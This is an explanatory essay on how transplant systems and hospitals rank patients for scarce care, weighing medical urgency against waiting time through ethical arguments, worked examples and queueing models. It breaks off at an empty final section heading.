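# When medical urgency should override waiting time in the algorithmic allocation of scarce care

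## The allocation problem and the terms used to describe it

Medical care is scarce when not everyone who needs it can get it in time, as with donor hearts, intensive care beds and doctors in emergency departments. Transplant systems and hospitals ration it with ranking rules, many of which now run on computers. The simplest rule is first-come order, which serves patients in the order they arrived or joined the list. Most systems depart from this order for patients who may die soon, but how far they depart from it varies widely. Transplant systems have the most detailed written rules, and their terms also apply in the other settings.

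### One heart, three patients

Suppose a donor heart becomes available and suits three patients equally well. Ruth joined the waiting list three years ago, and an implanted pump keeps her stable. Owen joined two weeks ago, is in intensive care, and will probably die within three months. Farah joined eight months ago. Her heart is failing steadily, but she is otherwise healthy and would do very well with a transplant.

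| | Ruth | Owen | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the list | 36 months | 2 weeks | 8 months |
| Chance of death within 90 days without a transplant | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Expected survival over the next five years without a transplant | 3.5 years | 0.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Expected survival over the next five years with a transplant | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Gain from the transplant | 0.8 years | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |

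Under first-come order, the only available heart goes to Ruth. It goes to Owen if priority is given to whoever is most likely to die soon, and to Farah if the aim is to gain the most years of life. There are serious moral arguments for each rule.

The quantities in the table depend on how they are defined. Waiting time, for example, is the time credited to a patient for ranking, counted from a start date that the rule sets. If Farah's doctors diagnosed her heart failure six years ago but referred her to a transplant centre only last winter, a rule that counts from diagnosis puts her ahead of Ruth.

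Medical urgency is how likely a patient is to die or suffer lasting harm soon if not treated. It can't be observed directly, so allocation rules use either an estimate from test results or an inference from something visible, depending on the organ. The US National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies* reports that, as of 2022, liver allocation was based on a candidate's likelihood of dying on the waiting list, while heart allocation used the patient's treatment as a proxy for urgency. Because doctors choose the treatment, they have some control over how urgent a heart patient's case is rated.

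Transplant benefit is expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without one, over a stated period. Farah gains the most over five years, but Owen could gain more than her over one year. If the transplant raises his expected survival in that year from 0.3 to 0.65 years and hers from 0.7 to 0.95, he gains about four months and she gains three. Over a short period, ranking patients by benefit is much like ranking them by urgency, because most of a healthier patient's gain comes later.

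### Turning attributes into an order

One way to combine these attributes is to sort patients into priority tiers, which are ranked classes, and use a further rule to order patients within each tier. A committee might put everyone with more than a 50% chance of dying within 90 days in the top tier and rank by waiting time within tiers. Owen is then the only patient in the top tier, so he gets the heart. If the committee lowers the threshold to 15%, Farah joins him there. She has waited longer, so she gets the heart, and Owen comes second although he is three and a half times as likely to die. The US federal rule on transplant policy, published in eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, requires enough categories to avoid grouping together patients whose urgency differs substantially.

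The other common device is a composite score, a weighted sum of several attributes that ranks candidates on one scale. For example, a committee might award up to 50 points for urgency, 30 for benefit and 20 for waiting time. Patients earn urgency points in proportion to their 90-day risk of death, benefit points in proportion to the years gained out of five, and waiting points in proportion to time on the list, with the maximum at 36 months. Owen leads with 47 points, ahead of Farah with 33 and Ruth with 27. If the committee swaps the weights for urgency and waiting time, Ruth leads with 56 and Owen drops to last with 27. With 70 points for benefit, 20 for urgency and 10 for waiting, Farah ranks first.

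In a composite score, deciding how much urgency should count means choosing its weight. If benefit stays at 30 points, Ruth ranks first until urgency gets about 38 of the remaining 70, and above that Owen does. The scale used to convert each attribute into points matters as much as the weights. If waiting time earned full marks only at ten years instead of three in the version that Ruth won, she would fall from first to last and Owen would edge past Farah by 26.2 points to 25.9, even with the same weights.

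Real composite scores have more parts. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes US allocation rules, uses one for some organs. Its policies define the composite allocation score as a total, from 0 to 100, of separate scores for separate goals (OPTN, 2024).

A match run is the computer-generated ranking of candidates for one donor organ. The software first removes candidates whom the organ does not suit, for instance because of blood type or size, and then ranks the rest. If a donor heart were too large for Owen's chest, he would be left off the list for it, however urgent his case. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit contractor that supports the matching system, describes a pool of patients that the software searches afresh for every organ. Because there is no standing queue, a patient has no rank until a particular organ arrives.

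A match run can also be no better than the records it uses. According to research cited by the National Academies, 14% to 20% of the deceased-donor kidneys transplanted between 2008 and 2015 had first been offered to at least one candidate who was already dead.

The formula is inaccurate for some patients. Farah, for example, might have a rare rhythm disorder that makes sudden death far more likely than her test results suggest. Her doctors could then request an exception, which is extra priority for a patient whose urgency the standard score is thought to understate. In US liver allocation, a national review board decides these requests. If it does not decide within 21 days, then under OPTN policies the candidate receives the score the hospital requested.

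### Three kinds of shortage

How much any of this matters depends on what happens to the people who do not come first.

In most emergency departments nearly everyone eventually gets treatment, so the ranking determines how long each patient waits. If three patients each need 20 minutes with a single doctor, they wait 0, 20 and 40 minutes, an hour in total, whatever the order. Moving a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a sprained ankle makes the patient with the sprain wait 20 minutes longer and may save the other's life. Real cases are usually less simple, because some people give up and leave and some deteriorate in the waiting room, but delay is the main consequence of losing one's place.

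Organs, by contrast, are in persistent scarcity, a shortage in which some patients will never be treated. The federal government counts 103,223 people on the US waiting list. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) reports that about 100,000 people are waiting at any given time, most of them for a kidney, and that just over 49,000 transplants took place in 2025, a record that still did not clear the list. OPTN reports one new registration every ten minutes, while another official figure is one every eight, so between about 53,000 and 66,000 registrations are added each year. About 13 people die each day while waiting.

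Under those conditions, a place near the top of the list can affect whether a patient survives, as well as how long they wait. When Owen gets the heart, Ruth and Farah keep waiting, and one of them may die before receiving a transplant. Transplant systems track deaths among listed patients before transplant as waiting-list mortality. They often include patients removed from the list for being too sick for surgery, because those patients have also lost the chance of a transplant.

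The British list is smaller but follows the same pattern. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) recorded 8,280 patients on 31 March 2026, excluding those temporarily suspended from the list, up from 6,260 four years earlier. Kidneys account for the entire rise. The lists for hearts, lungs and livers shrank over the same period. The organ shortage is therefore several shortages of different severity, and a rule that suits one organ may be wrong for another.

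A third situation is a sudden shortage of intensive care beds or ventilators, as in a pandemic. Many patients arrive within days, a large share of them are urgent, and there may be no existing waiting list. First-come order then favours whoever fell ill early or lives near the hospital. Unlike a heart, a ventilator can be reused. In twenty days it can serve one patient who needs it the whole time or four who need it for five days each, so expected length of use matters. Reuse also raises the question of whether doctors may take a ventilator away from someone who is already on it. Because the shortage is temporary, a rule for it may operate for only a few weeks, with little chance to correct it from experience.

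### Who does what

In the United States, a transplant centre, which is a hospital with an approved programme for the organ in question, first decides whether to put a patient on the waiting list. *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, counts 250 such hospitals and describes their discretion over listing as wide, because OPTN sets no criteria that they must use to judge who is suitable. The centre also supplies the clinical data used to rank patients.

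When a potential donor dies, the region's organ procurement organization seeks the family's consent, recovers the organs and enters the donor's details into the matching system. There are 55 of these nonprofits. The system produces a ranked list of candidates, called the match run, and the organization makes offers down the list. The first candidate's transplant team must quickly accept or decline, and if it declines, the offer passes to the next candidate. Transplant centres differ widely in which organs they will take. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told ABC News of a large study that found a 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney. Much of what happens to candidates depends on which hospital listed them, as well as on their place in the match run.

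OPTN writes the rules that produce the order. Congress created it in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the federal health department, oversees it. Its board of directors and specialist committees draft policies, put them out for public comment and vote on them. For decades UNOS held the only contract to run the network, and until recently the two had the same board. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that OPTN now has its own elected board, and that several contractors share the work, with UNOS keeping the part that includes the national matching system.

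In 1998 the US health department issued a rule that would have ranked patients by medical need, regardless of where they lived, and given the health secretary a central part in making policy. At the time, organs generally stayed in the area where they were recovered unless no patient there could use them, so a local patient could get an organ ahead of a sicker patient elsewhere. The president of UNOS argued that the change would cause more deaths and longer waits and force smaller centres to close. Congress delayed the rule twice. The version that took effect in March 2000 did not require a single national list and left the secretary to review policies after they were adopted.

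That rule is still in force. It requires that rankings "shall be ordered from most to least medically urgent", which could favour Owen, but it also requires OPTN to seek the best use of donated organs and avoid futile transplants, aims that could favour Farah. The rule also recognises that life-sustaining technology, such as dialysis, may justify a different approach to ranking, and kidney allocation ranks candidates primarily by waiting time.

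An OPTN policy becomes enforceable under the federal rule only once the secretary approves it and publishes it in the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of early 2025, no current policy had gone through that step. Hospitals follow the policies anyway. OPTN members agree to comply and can lose their membership if they don't, and the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and those with kidney failure, requires transplant hospitals and procurement organizations to be members.

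In the United Kingdom a single public body, NHS Blood and Transplant, does most of what the American system divides among OPTN, its contractors and the procurement organizations. It keeps the national list, arranges organ recovery, runs the matching and publishes the allocation policies, which it develops with advisory groups of clinicians and patients. Hospitals still decide whom to list and whether to accept an offer.

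### Fixed formulas and learned models

The composite score for Ruth, Owen and Farah is an algorithm, meaning a fixed procedure that turns records into a ranking, although it does not need artificial intelligence. OPTN also uses the word, defining its match system as "the computerized algorithm used to prioritize patients waiting for organs". A forerunner of UNOS already had a computer-based system for sharing organs by 1977.

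A learned model gets its numbers in another way. With a committee's formula, people choose the attributes and argue over the weights. With a learned model, developers choose an outcome to predict, such as death within 90 days, and gather the records of past patients. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights that best reproduce what happened to them. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model computes a sum

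z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

in which each x is a measurement, such as a blood value, and each b is a weight that the fitting procedure sets. It then converts the sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Larger models, such as neural networks, replace this one sum with thousands or millions of fitted numbers. A doctor can recalculate a committee's formula by hand and see why Owen outranks Farah. Nobody can do that with a large network, although other techniques give partial explanations.

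The line between a rule and a predictive model is blurred. Committees often take a risk equation fitted to patient data and write it into policy in fixed form. Like any other rule, it is then public and changes by board vote. By contrast, a model that its developers refit every few months can reorder patients without anyone having decided that it should.

Whether urgency deserves 50 points or 20 is a judgement about what the system is for, so data cannot settle it, although they can improve the estimate of Owen's risk. Developers who train a model to imitate past allocation decisions also make this judgement, because they adopt whatever weights those decisions implied.

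Allocating scarce care makes estimates of risk harder to check. The usual check is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the patients a model gives a 70% chance of dying within 90 days, about 70% should die in that time. But if Owen gets a heart on his third day in intensive care, no one can observe whether he would have survived to the ninetieth day without it. The better a system is at rescuing its most urgent patients, the fewer untreated cases like his remain for training a model, and developers have to fill the gap with assumptions.

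## The moral case for waiting time and for urgency

Even a perfect estimate of Owen's risk would not settle whether he should get the heart before Ruth, who joined the list almost three years earlier. Many people feel that she has a claim he lacks because she was there first. In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) defend the use of waiting time but deny that waiting in itself gives anyone a claim.

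### Why pushing in is wrong

They start with a supermarket checkout. A shopper with a full trolley needs five minutes at the till, and the shopper behind, who has two items, needs one. If the full trolley goes first, the shoppers finish after five and six minutes. If the two items go first, they finish after one and six. The second order is better overall, because the first shopper served finishes sooner and the last still finishes after six minutes. Yet most people would be furious if the shopper behind pushed in, which suggests that arriving first creates a right.

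John and Millum doubt that waiting in itself gives anyone a right to scarce care. The closest thing to a theory behind such a right is John Locke's account of property, which says that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nobody can meet that condition with a scarce good, because whoever takes it leaves less for the rest. Feelings about queues also vary with local custom. British passengers resent anyone who boards a bus ahead of people who reached the stop earlier, while in many parts of the United States nobody minds. And if waiting mattered in itself, there would have to be one correct moment to start counting it. The "first" intensive care patient could be the first to fall ill, to reach the hospital or to get a diagnosis.

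John and Millum add two cases. In the first, the US government announces that it will distribute a scarce supply of the antiviral drug Tamiflu, and gives a commission until the end of the week to decide who should get it. Frightened people start queuing at once. John and Millum doubt that these people have forced the commission to adopt first-come order, or even to give their waiting any weight. In the second, a shopper with a few items uses the express checkout and leaves before people who arrived earlier with full trolleys. Like the shopper who pushed in, the store has broken first-come order for the sake of efficiency, but nobody feels wronged.

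The two shoppers differ because the express checkout is part of the rules. John and Millum conclude that pushing in is wrong because it is unfair play, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Everyone in a queue holds back, and everyone gains from the order that results. Someone who pushes in takes advantage of the others' restraint and makes them wait longer. The duty not to push in applies only if the queue is sufficiently just. The people who run a queue also have a duty to follow its rules, because they have made a commitment to those who joined it.

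On this account, a surgeon who moved Owen ahead of Ruth under a rule based on waiting time would wrong her. But if the rule puts urgent patients first, Owen is not jumping the queue, just as the shopper at the express checkout is not. Changing the rule is harder to judge. A committee may decide that urgency should count for more from now on, but patients who have waited for years under the old rule relied on a commitment. John and Millum think there are strong reasons to keep such commitments, but they do not say how many deaths under the old rule would outweigh those reasons.

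A rival defence of waiting time appeals to desert. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* (2023) sets out the argument that people who wait invest some of their limited time, and that fairness requires a return on the investment. John and Millum reject this argument for life-saving care. Waiting is often involuntary, as Ruth's three years on a list were, and it may reflect privilege or free time as much as effort.

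### What waiting time is good for

If waiting time does not matter in itself, a committee writing new rules needs another reason to count it. John and Millum offer efficiency, equality and fairness as reasons, all of which depend on the candidates being "relevantly similar".

A queue is efficient because the allocator can serve the first person at once, without finding and assessing everyone else who might need the good. This helps when doctors cannot know who will need an intensive care bed tomorrow, or when the goods spoil. The argument is weak for donated organs, which John and Millum include among the goods that spoil, because a match run already covers every suitable candidate and could sort them by urgency or by a random number just as quickly. A staff paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics found no utilitarian justification for counting waiting time in organ allocation and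 treated it as serving equity alone.

The argument from equality is better suited to organs. Suppose ten people need a kidney, and one more patient and one more kidney arrive each day. All patients decline at the same rate and can safely wait ten days. In first-come order, everyone after the first ten waits exactly ten days. With a daily lottery, the average wait would be about the same, but roughly one patient in ten would get a kidney at the first draw, and more than a third would still be waiting after the ten safe days.

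John and Millum then consider a case where kidneys are scarcer, with two new patients a day and still only one kidney. In first-come order, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap kidneys, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The total is nine days in both cases, but the squared deviations from the average wait add up to 5.5 in the first and 9.5 in the second. Among the orders that keep total waiting as low as possible, first-come order always gives the smallest spread. Allocators could make the waits equal by holding kidneys back until everyone had waited three days, but that would leave five of the six patients worse off and nobody better off.

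A queue gives candidates a fair and equal chance when the allocator has no reason to expect any of them to be ahead of the others. Waiting in the same queue also shows that they have equal standing. John and Millum cite an account of government offices in rural eastern India, where poor women queue for hours, sometimes days, while local political bosses walk straight in.

### How similar is similar enough

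The equality argument holds only if waiting harms every candidate equally, which is clearly not true of Ruth and Owen. Suppose a second suitable heart were certain to arrive in ninety days. Owen would have a 70% chance of dying before then if Ruth got the first heart, while Ruth would have a 5% chance if Owen got it.

A further problem is that the example with two new patients a day leaves out deaths. Its queue grows for ever, and the thousandth patient waits 500 days, but on a real list many patients would die first. John and Millum reply in a footnote that first-come order still gives the most equal result, provided that patients had roughly equal prognoses when they joined. But a match run may take place years later, when some patients have declined and doctors know which ones. John and Millum themselves say that first-come order performs worse the more allocators know about such differences.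 So patients need to have similar prognoses when the organ arrives, not just when they join the list.

It is less clear how large a difference must be before it counts. John and Millum give two easy cases. A good biological match should count because it greatly improves a patient's prospects with a kidney, but whether someone has had a seasonal cold should not. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), similarly asks doctors to put preventing premature death first when patients differ very substantially, and to use an objective mechanism when they do not. Members of the public seem to hold similar views. Participants in the focus groups in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* found waiting time quite fair as a criterion when urgency or benefit was equal. In a Canadian exercise in *Public values and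 guiding principles for implementing epitope compatibility in kidney transplantation*, some participants thought it unfair to rank a longer wait above greater urgency, although others thought the longer wait itself unfair.

Even an agreed threshold can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a rule ranks two patients by waiting time if their 90-day risks of death are within ten percentage points of each other, and by urgency otherwise. Ana has a 20% risk and has waited three years, Ben has a 28% risk and has waited two, and Carla has a 36% risk and has waited one. Ana comes before Ben, and Ben comes before Carla, because in each pair the risks are close and the first patient has waited longer. But Carla comes before Ana, because Carla's risk is 16 points higher, so none of the three ranks first.

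Priority tiers avoid the circle, but they separate nearly identical patients who fall on either side of a boundary. A composite score avoids it too, but it gives up the idea of similarity, since any difference in urgency, however small, can be traded against some amount of waiting. Similarity also depends on what doctors can measure. If no test can distinguish a 20% risk from a 28% one, waiting time is a reasonable way to choose between Ana and Ben. With a better test, fewer cases would be decided by waiting time.

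### Queues, lotteries and privilege

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) notes that ethicists tend to criticize both first-come and sickest-first rules for organs. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel make an influential version of this criticism in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). They call a principle insufficient if it ignores something morally relevant, and flawed if it lets something irrelevant affect the outcome. An insufficient principle can be combined with others, but they think a flawed one should be left out.

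They judge first-come order to be flawed in practice because it favours people who are well off, who hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. Childress, in *Bioethical Underpinnings of a Fair, Equitable, & Transparent Deceased Donor Organ Procurement*, cites a 1999 Institute of Medicine finding that the main barrier for poor people is getting onto the transplant waiting list. Critics cited by the President's Council on Bioethics add that doctors differ in when they list patients, so two equally ill people can have very different waiting times.

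James Childress, a bioethicist at the University of Virginia, is cited on both sides of this debate. John and Millum list his 2001 article on organ allocation among critiques of waiting time, whereas Persad and colleagues cite it as support for first-come order. The two readings are compatible, because someone can approve of a queue among people who had an equal chance to join it and still object to how American patients get onto the waiting list.

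Persad and colleagues prefer a lottery for choosing between roughly equal candidates because it is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. Childress had proposed random selection for scarce life-saving treatment decades earlier, and *Rationality and allocating scarce medical resources* (1995) criticises his proposal. Some philosophers hold that fairness between equally deserving people requires a lottery.

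John and Millum reply that a coin toss is fair because the allocator cannot predict who will win and the result does not depend on any fixed trait of the candidates. A queue can have both features. Their example is a ward where patients press a button for non-urgent help and nurses come in the order of the calls. Defenders of lotteries may answer that a coin gives each person a real 50% chance, regardless of what the allocator knows. But a coin toss and the order in which people arrive are both ordinary physical events, so if one can have real odds, the other can too.

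In practice, they argue, lotteries can favour the rich too. Wealthy Americans can join transplant lists in several places, each with its own supply of organs, which is like buying extra lottery tickets. Hospitals can make queues fairer, for example by giving more help to patients who find the health system hard to understand, or by replacing physical queues with virtual ones.

The ticket example is weaker than it looks, because a single national draw with one ticket per patient would end the practice. Childress's point about access is harder for supporters of lotteries to answer. A patient who never gets onto the list can neither win a draw nor be ranked by urgency. Still, a queue penalizes late listing twice. If two people's kidneys failed on the same day and one joined the list a year after the other, the later one would miss a year of draws in a lottery but then have the same chance as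 anyone else, whereas in a queue he would lose that year and also stay behind the other patient for as long as both were waiting. Counting waiting time from the day their kidneys failed would remove the second penalty. John and Millum can accept such a rule, since they think allocators should choose whichever start date works best.

A practical flaw may be a reason to repair a principle rather than discard it, and Persad and colleagues discard this one too quickly. They are also inconsistent, because they keep priority for people in essential occupations during public health emergencies even though they describe it as open to abuse.

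### The case for the sickest, and against

Persad and colleagues criticize urgency even more strongly, though they explain its appeal. Most people feel that they must save someone who is about to die, an impulse known as the rule of rescue. Many also believe that the worst off should come first, and the sickest patients are probably the worst off, since healthier ones may recover unaided or live long enough for a new treatment. Childress gives urgency as an example of a relevant difference, one that justifies treating two patients differently.

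One objection is that ranking patients by urgency leaves out how well they will do after treatment. Liver transplants, for instance, are less effective in the sickest patients. If this were the only problem, a committee could solve it by adding expected benefit to the formula, and Persad and colleagues would call the principle merely insufficient.

Their deeper objection draws on the philosopher Dan Brock's 2004 chapter "The misplaced role of urgency in allocation of persistently scarce life-saving organs", which they cite for the claim that how sick someone is at the moment is morally arbitrary when scarcity is genuine. Suppose one patient has sudden liver failure and another has liver disease that is progressing slowly. Saving the first now and the second later works if there will be enough livers for both, but in persistent scarcity the liver that later saves the second patient is one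 that a third patient needed. A sickest-first rule then favours people whose disease progresses quickly over people who will be just as ill in a year or two, and whether it saves more lives depends on the numbers.

A defender of urgency could say that the rule treats everyone alike over time, because the slowly declining patient will also go to the top when his own crisis comes. But there will be more crises than livers, and by then he may be too ill to do well with a transplant. A better defence is that he may never need the liver, because he may stabilise, respond to a drug or die of something else, while the patient in acute failure needs it now. Brock's objection is therefore strongest where doctors can be confident that the healthier patient will decline too.

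The appeal to the worst off is also ambiguous. The President's Council on Bioethics paper describes a hypothetical case in which two men need the same kidney. One is sixty, has waited longer, and is finding dialysis harder to bear. The other is thirty and otherwise healthy. The older man is worse off today, but the younger one will be worse off over his whole life if he dies at thirty-one. Persad and colleagues take the whole-life view. Their scheme gives most priority to people between roughly 15 and 40. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose between near-equals, but it excludes waiting time and current sickness. They thus avoid the arbitrariness of current illness by committing themselves to ranking patients by age, which critics call discrimination.

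### Last come, first served

If waiting has no moral weight of its own, a service could even reverse its queue. Haustein and Jox (2024), in *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care*, propose this for a psychiatric day hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, which treats 13- to 17-year-olds who have stopped attending school because of severe mental illness. The hospital has 18 places and an average stay of eight to nine months, so it can take about 25 patients a year, but two to three times as many are referred.

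The hospital used to keep an ordinary waiting list, and patients waited from a few weeks to over a year. Haustein and Jox think this did harm. Adolescents become harder to treat the longer they are out of school, so places went to patients whose illness had become chronic instead of to those whom staff could have helped early. Families and therapists who were counting on a place looked less hard for alternatives. Patients who turned 18 while waiting lost their chance of a place.

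Under the proposed rule, staff would consider the most recent referral first, starting no more than four weeks before a place comes free. If that patient does not take the place, staff would consider any newer referral or, failing that, the one before. Everyone else would know within weeks to look elsewhere. Haustein and Jox considered a lottery among everyone on the list, but it would still favour those who had waited longest, because they would have entered more draws.

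This rule does very badly on John and Millum's measure of equality because it makes waits as uneven as possible. But their measure compares patients who are all eventually treated. Most patients referred to the day hospital are never treated there, so Haustein and Jox compare chances of admission instead. First-come order gives the best chance to patients who can wait longest, which disadvantages a 17-year-old who is about to turn 18 or one who is deteriorating fast. A strict queue for a heart likewise favours stable patients like Ruth.

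The reversed queue also has weaknesses. A therapist who hears that a place is about to open can time a referral to win it, so Haustein and Jox want staff to keep vacancies confidential and limit repeat referrals. They also admit that the expected health gains are partly speculative. And the rule may rarely determine who gets a place, because by their own figures an exception to it would apply to most vacancies. With 25 vacancies a year, a place opens about every two weeks, and two or three referrals arrive on average in that time. When several arrive that close together, Haustein and Jox would have staff compare the patients and, if there are good clinical grounds for choosing between them, such as severity and motivation, choose on those grounds.

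They recommend considering the reversed queue only where some patients will inevitably go without care and staff cannot reliably grade need or benefit. Transplant lists meet the first condition but usually not the second, because doctors can estimate a patient's risk of death. Transplant patients also have fewer alternatives. An adolescent whom the day hospital turns away can continue outpatient therapy, but a patient with liver failure may have no other treatment.

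## How much is gained by serving the most urgent first

Suppose one organ is available today and a second will arrive after a time T. Two patients could use either. Patient A would gain L_A years from a transplant and will survive until the second organ arrives with probability s_A. For patient B the figures are L_B and s_B. If A goes first, the expected gain is L_A + s_B L_B, because A is sure of a transplant and B gets one only if he lives long enough. If B goes first, it is L_B + s_A L_A. Comparing the two, A should go first when

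L_A(1 − s_A) > L_B(1 − s_B)

Each side is the expected loss from making that patient wait, which is the years at stake multiplied by the chance of dying before the second organ comes. Medical urgency affects only the chance of dying, so a more urgent patient can still have a smaller expected loss from waiting.

### Two patients and two organs

If patient A has a 20% risk of dying each month and would gain 4 years from a transplant, while patient B has a 2% risk and would gain 12 years, the best order depends on how soon a second organ becomes available.

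| Months until the second organ | A's chance of surviving the wait | B's chance of surviving the wait | Expected years gained, A first | Expected years gained, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 94% | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| 12 | 7% | 78% | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 62% | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| 60 | almost 0% | 30% | 7.6 | 12.0 |

A should go first if the second organ is up to 19 months away, and B if it is 20 months away or more. Making A wait loses at most 4 years, and most of that loss comes within the first year of waiting. The loss from making B wait keeps growing towards 12 years.

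For a short wait, the chance of dying is roughly the monthly risk times the number of months, so the rule compares each patient's benefit multiplied by monthly risk, which is 0.8 for A and 0.24 for B. For a very long wait, both patients will almost certainly die before the second organ comes, so urgency no longer affects the comparison and the rule compares only the benefits, 4 years for A and 12 for B.

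The right order for treating the same two patients may therefore depend on the hospital's supply. As Jacobson, Argon and Ziya (2012) point out, triage protocols for mass-casualty events base each patient's priority on injuries alone, so they do not account for supply.

The calculation assumes that a transplant is worth as much later as it is now. If a three-month delay cut B's gain from 12 years to 10, B should go first even at T = 3, by 14.0 years to 13.4. A low risk of death during the wait therefore does not prove that a patient can safely wait.

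### When every organ is contested

In this example, the second organ is reserved for whichever patient has to wait. Brock objects to sickest-first rules because, when scarcity is persistent, no organ is reserved for that patient.

Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models a waiting list that patients leave either with a transplant or without one, for example by dying. Once the list reaches a steady size, the number who join each year equals the number who leave. If 1,000 people join in a year and all 600 available organs are transplanted, 400 people leave without a transplant under any ranking rule, and the choice of rule affects only which people those are.

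Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are like A and half are like B, and 400 must go untreated whichever rule is used. A rule that puts the most urgent first treats about 500 patients like A and 100 like B, who gain 3,200 years in total. The opposite rule treats 500 like B and 100 like A, who gain 6,400 years.

Okada proves that the best rule ranks patients by how much they would gain from a transplant and uses their death rates only to break ties. For this proof, Okada assumes that there is one type of organ, that every patient has the same chance of compatibility, and that patients who would gain more have death rates at least as high. A and B do not meet the last condition, because B would gain more but has a lower death rate.

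Treating the total of 400 as fixed also has limits. Some organs go unused because no suitable patient is available, and Okada cites an unused share of roughly 20% for kidneys recovered in the United States. A ranking rule that wasted fewer organs would reduce the number of patients who miss out. Some patients like B may also never need a transplant, which restores part of the case for urgency. Where the shortage is slight, the patient who waits will usually get an organ soon, so the result is closer to the first row of the table.

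### The value of an imperfect score

So far the allocator has known which patient is A. In practice he has a score that is sometimes wrong. To see what it is worth, count the patients who live to receive a transplant instead of the years they gain. With the second organ three months away, the expected number is 1.94 if A goes first and 1.51 if B does, a difference of 0.43. First-come order puts A first half the time if arrival is unrelated to risk. A score that orders the pair correctly with probability p therefore gains

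(p − 0.5) × 0.43

lives per pair. At p = 0.6 that is 0.04, or one life for every 23 pairs. At p = 0.9 it is 0.17, or one for every six.

These gains must outweigh the cost of the tests and any harm from manipulation. Suppose hospitals manipulate records or treatment so that the score puts 10 more of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. A score with p = 0.6 falls to 0.5 and is no better than first-come order, which needs no tests. A score with p = 0.9 falls to 0.8 and still gains 0.13 lives per pair. A weak score is therefore hard to justify unless it is cheap and difficult to manipulate.

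If arrival order is related to risk and puts the more urgent patient first with probability q, the gain becomes (p − q) × 0.43. On a list where fragile patients die early, those who have waited longest tend to be stable, so q is below a half and even a poor score does some good. If instead everyone joins at the same stage of illness and then declines, the patients who have waited longest are the sickest, so first-come order is already a rough measure of urgency.

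Accuracy helps only if the score measures the right thing. With the second organ 24 months away, putting A first loses 0.63 expected years. An urgency score with p = 0.9 then does worse than first-come order by about three months of life per pair, compared with less than a month for a score with p = 0.6. The more accurate score does more harm because it puts A first more often, when the allocator should be ranking by benefit.

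### The cμ rule, with and without deaths

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a similar rule for services that eventually treat everyone. Suppose a doctor has two patients: A, who needs an hour with the doctor and suffers 6 units of harm per hour of waiting, and B, who needs 20 minutes and suffers 3 units per hour. Treating A first makes B wait an hour, which does 3 units of harm, while treating B first makes A wait 20 minutes, which does 2. B should go first, despite being less urgent, because B is quicker to treat.

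In general, the doctor should rank patients by c × μ, where c is the harm per hour of waiting and μ is the number of such patients the doctor could treat in an hour. Here that gives 6 × 1 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9. *Assigning Priorities (or Not) in Service Systems with Nonlinear Waiting Costs* (Ouyang, Argon and Ziya, 2021) traces this cμ rule to a 1961 proof by Cox and Smith for a single server with random arrivals. The rule assumes that harm grows in direct proportion to the wait, that the doctor knows each patient's c and μ, and that nobody dies or gives up in the queue.

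In *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010) allow customers to leave before they are served. They show that ranking customers by cμ/θ, where θ is the rate at which waiting customers leave, minimises the average cost of waiting. The proof holds in the limit of many servers, when demand exceeds capacity and each type of customer has a constant risk of leaving.

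This rule can be perverse when applied directly to patients. If a month of waiting counts as equally bad for A and B, B's index is about ten times A's, because A will soon die and A's waiting will then stop counting. That may be tolerable in a call centre, one of the applications Atar and colleagues have in mind, where a customer who leaves the queue has only hung up.

To fix this, they add a penalty for each customer who leaves unserved. If that penalty is the only cost, θ cancels out and the index becomes the penalty times μ. For transplants, the penalty is the years lost, and μ is the same for everyone because each patient needs one organ. B therefore ranks above A by 12 to 4, as in the two-patient rule when the wait is very long. This version works without Okada's condition that patients who gain more also die at least as fast.

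*Dynamic fluid-based scheduling in a multi-class abandonment queue* (Larrañaga, Ayesta and Verloop, 2013) shows when each rule is best in a model with one server and two types of customer, where averages replace random arrivals and departures. When the server has enough capacity, the cμ rule is best while few people are waiting and cμ/θ is best while many are. When demand exceeds capacity, cμ/θ is best in the long run. If death is the only harm counted, c is the benefit lost multiplied by the death rate, so the cμ rule puts A first. A hospital with enough capacity that followed this model would treat A first when the queue is short and B first when it is long.

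Patients can also get worse or better while they wait. *Optimal Scheduling of Proactive Service with Customer Deterioration and Improvement*, by Hu, Chan and Dong, models moderately ill patients who may become urgent or may recover without treatment. Suppose early treatment takes two days in intensive care and late treatment takes five. If everyone who becomes urgent gets treated, early treatment saves bed-days when more than 40% of the moderate patients would otherwise deteriorate. If only 20% would, early treatment uses more bed-days than it saves, mostly on patients who would never have needed intensive care. Whether to treat patients early therefore depends on how well doctors can predict who will deteriorate.

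### Sorting patients when the signs are unreliable

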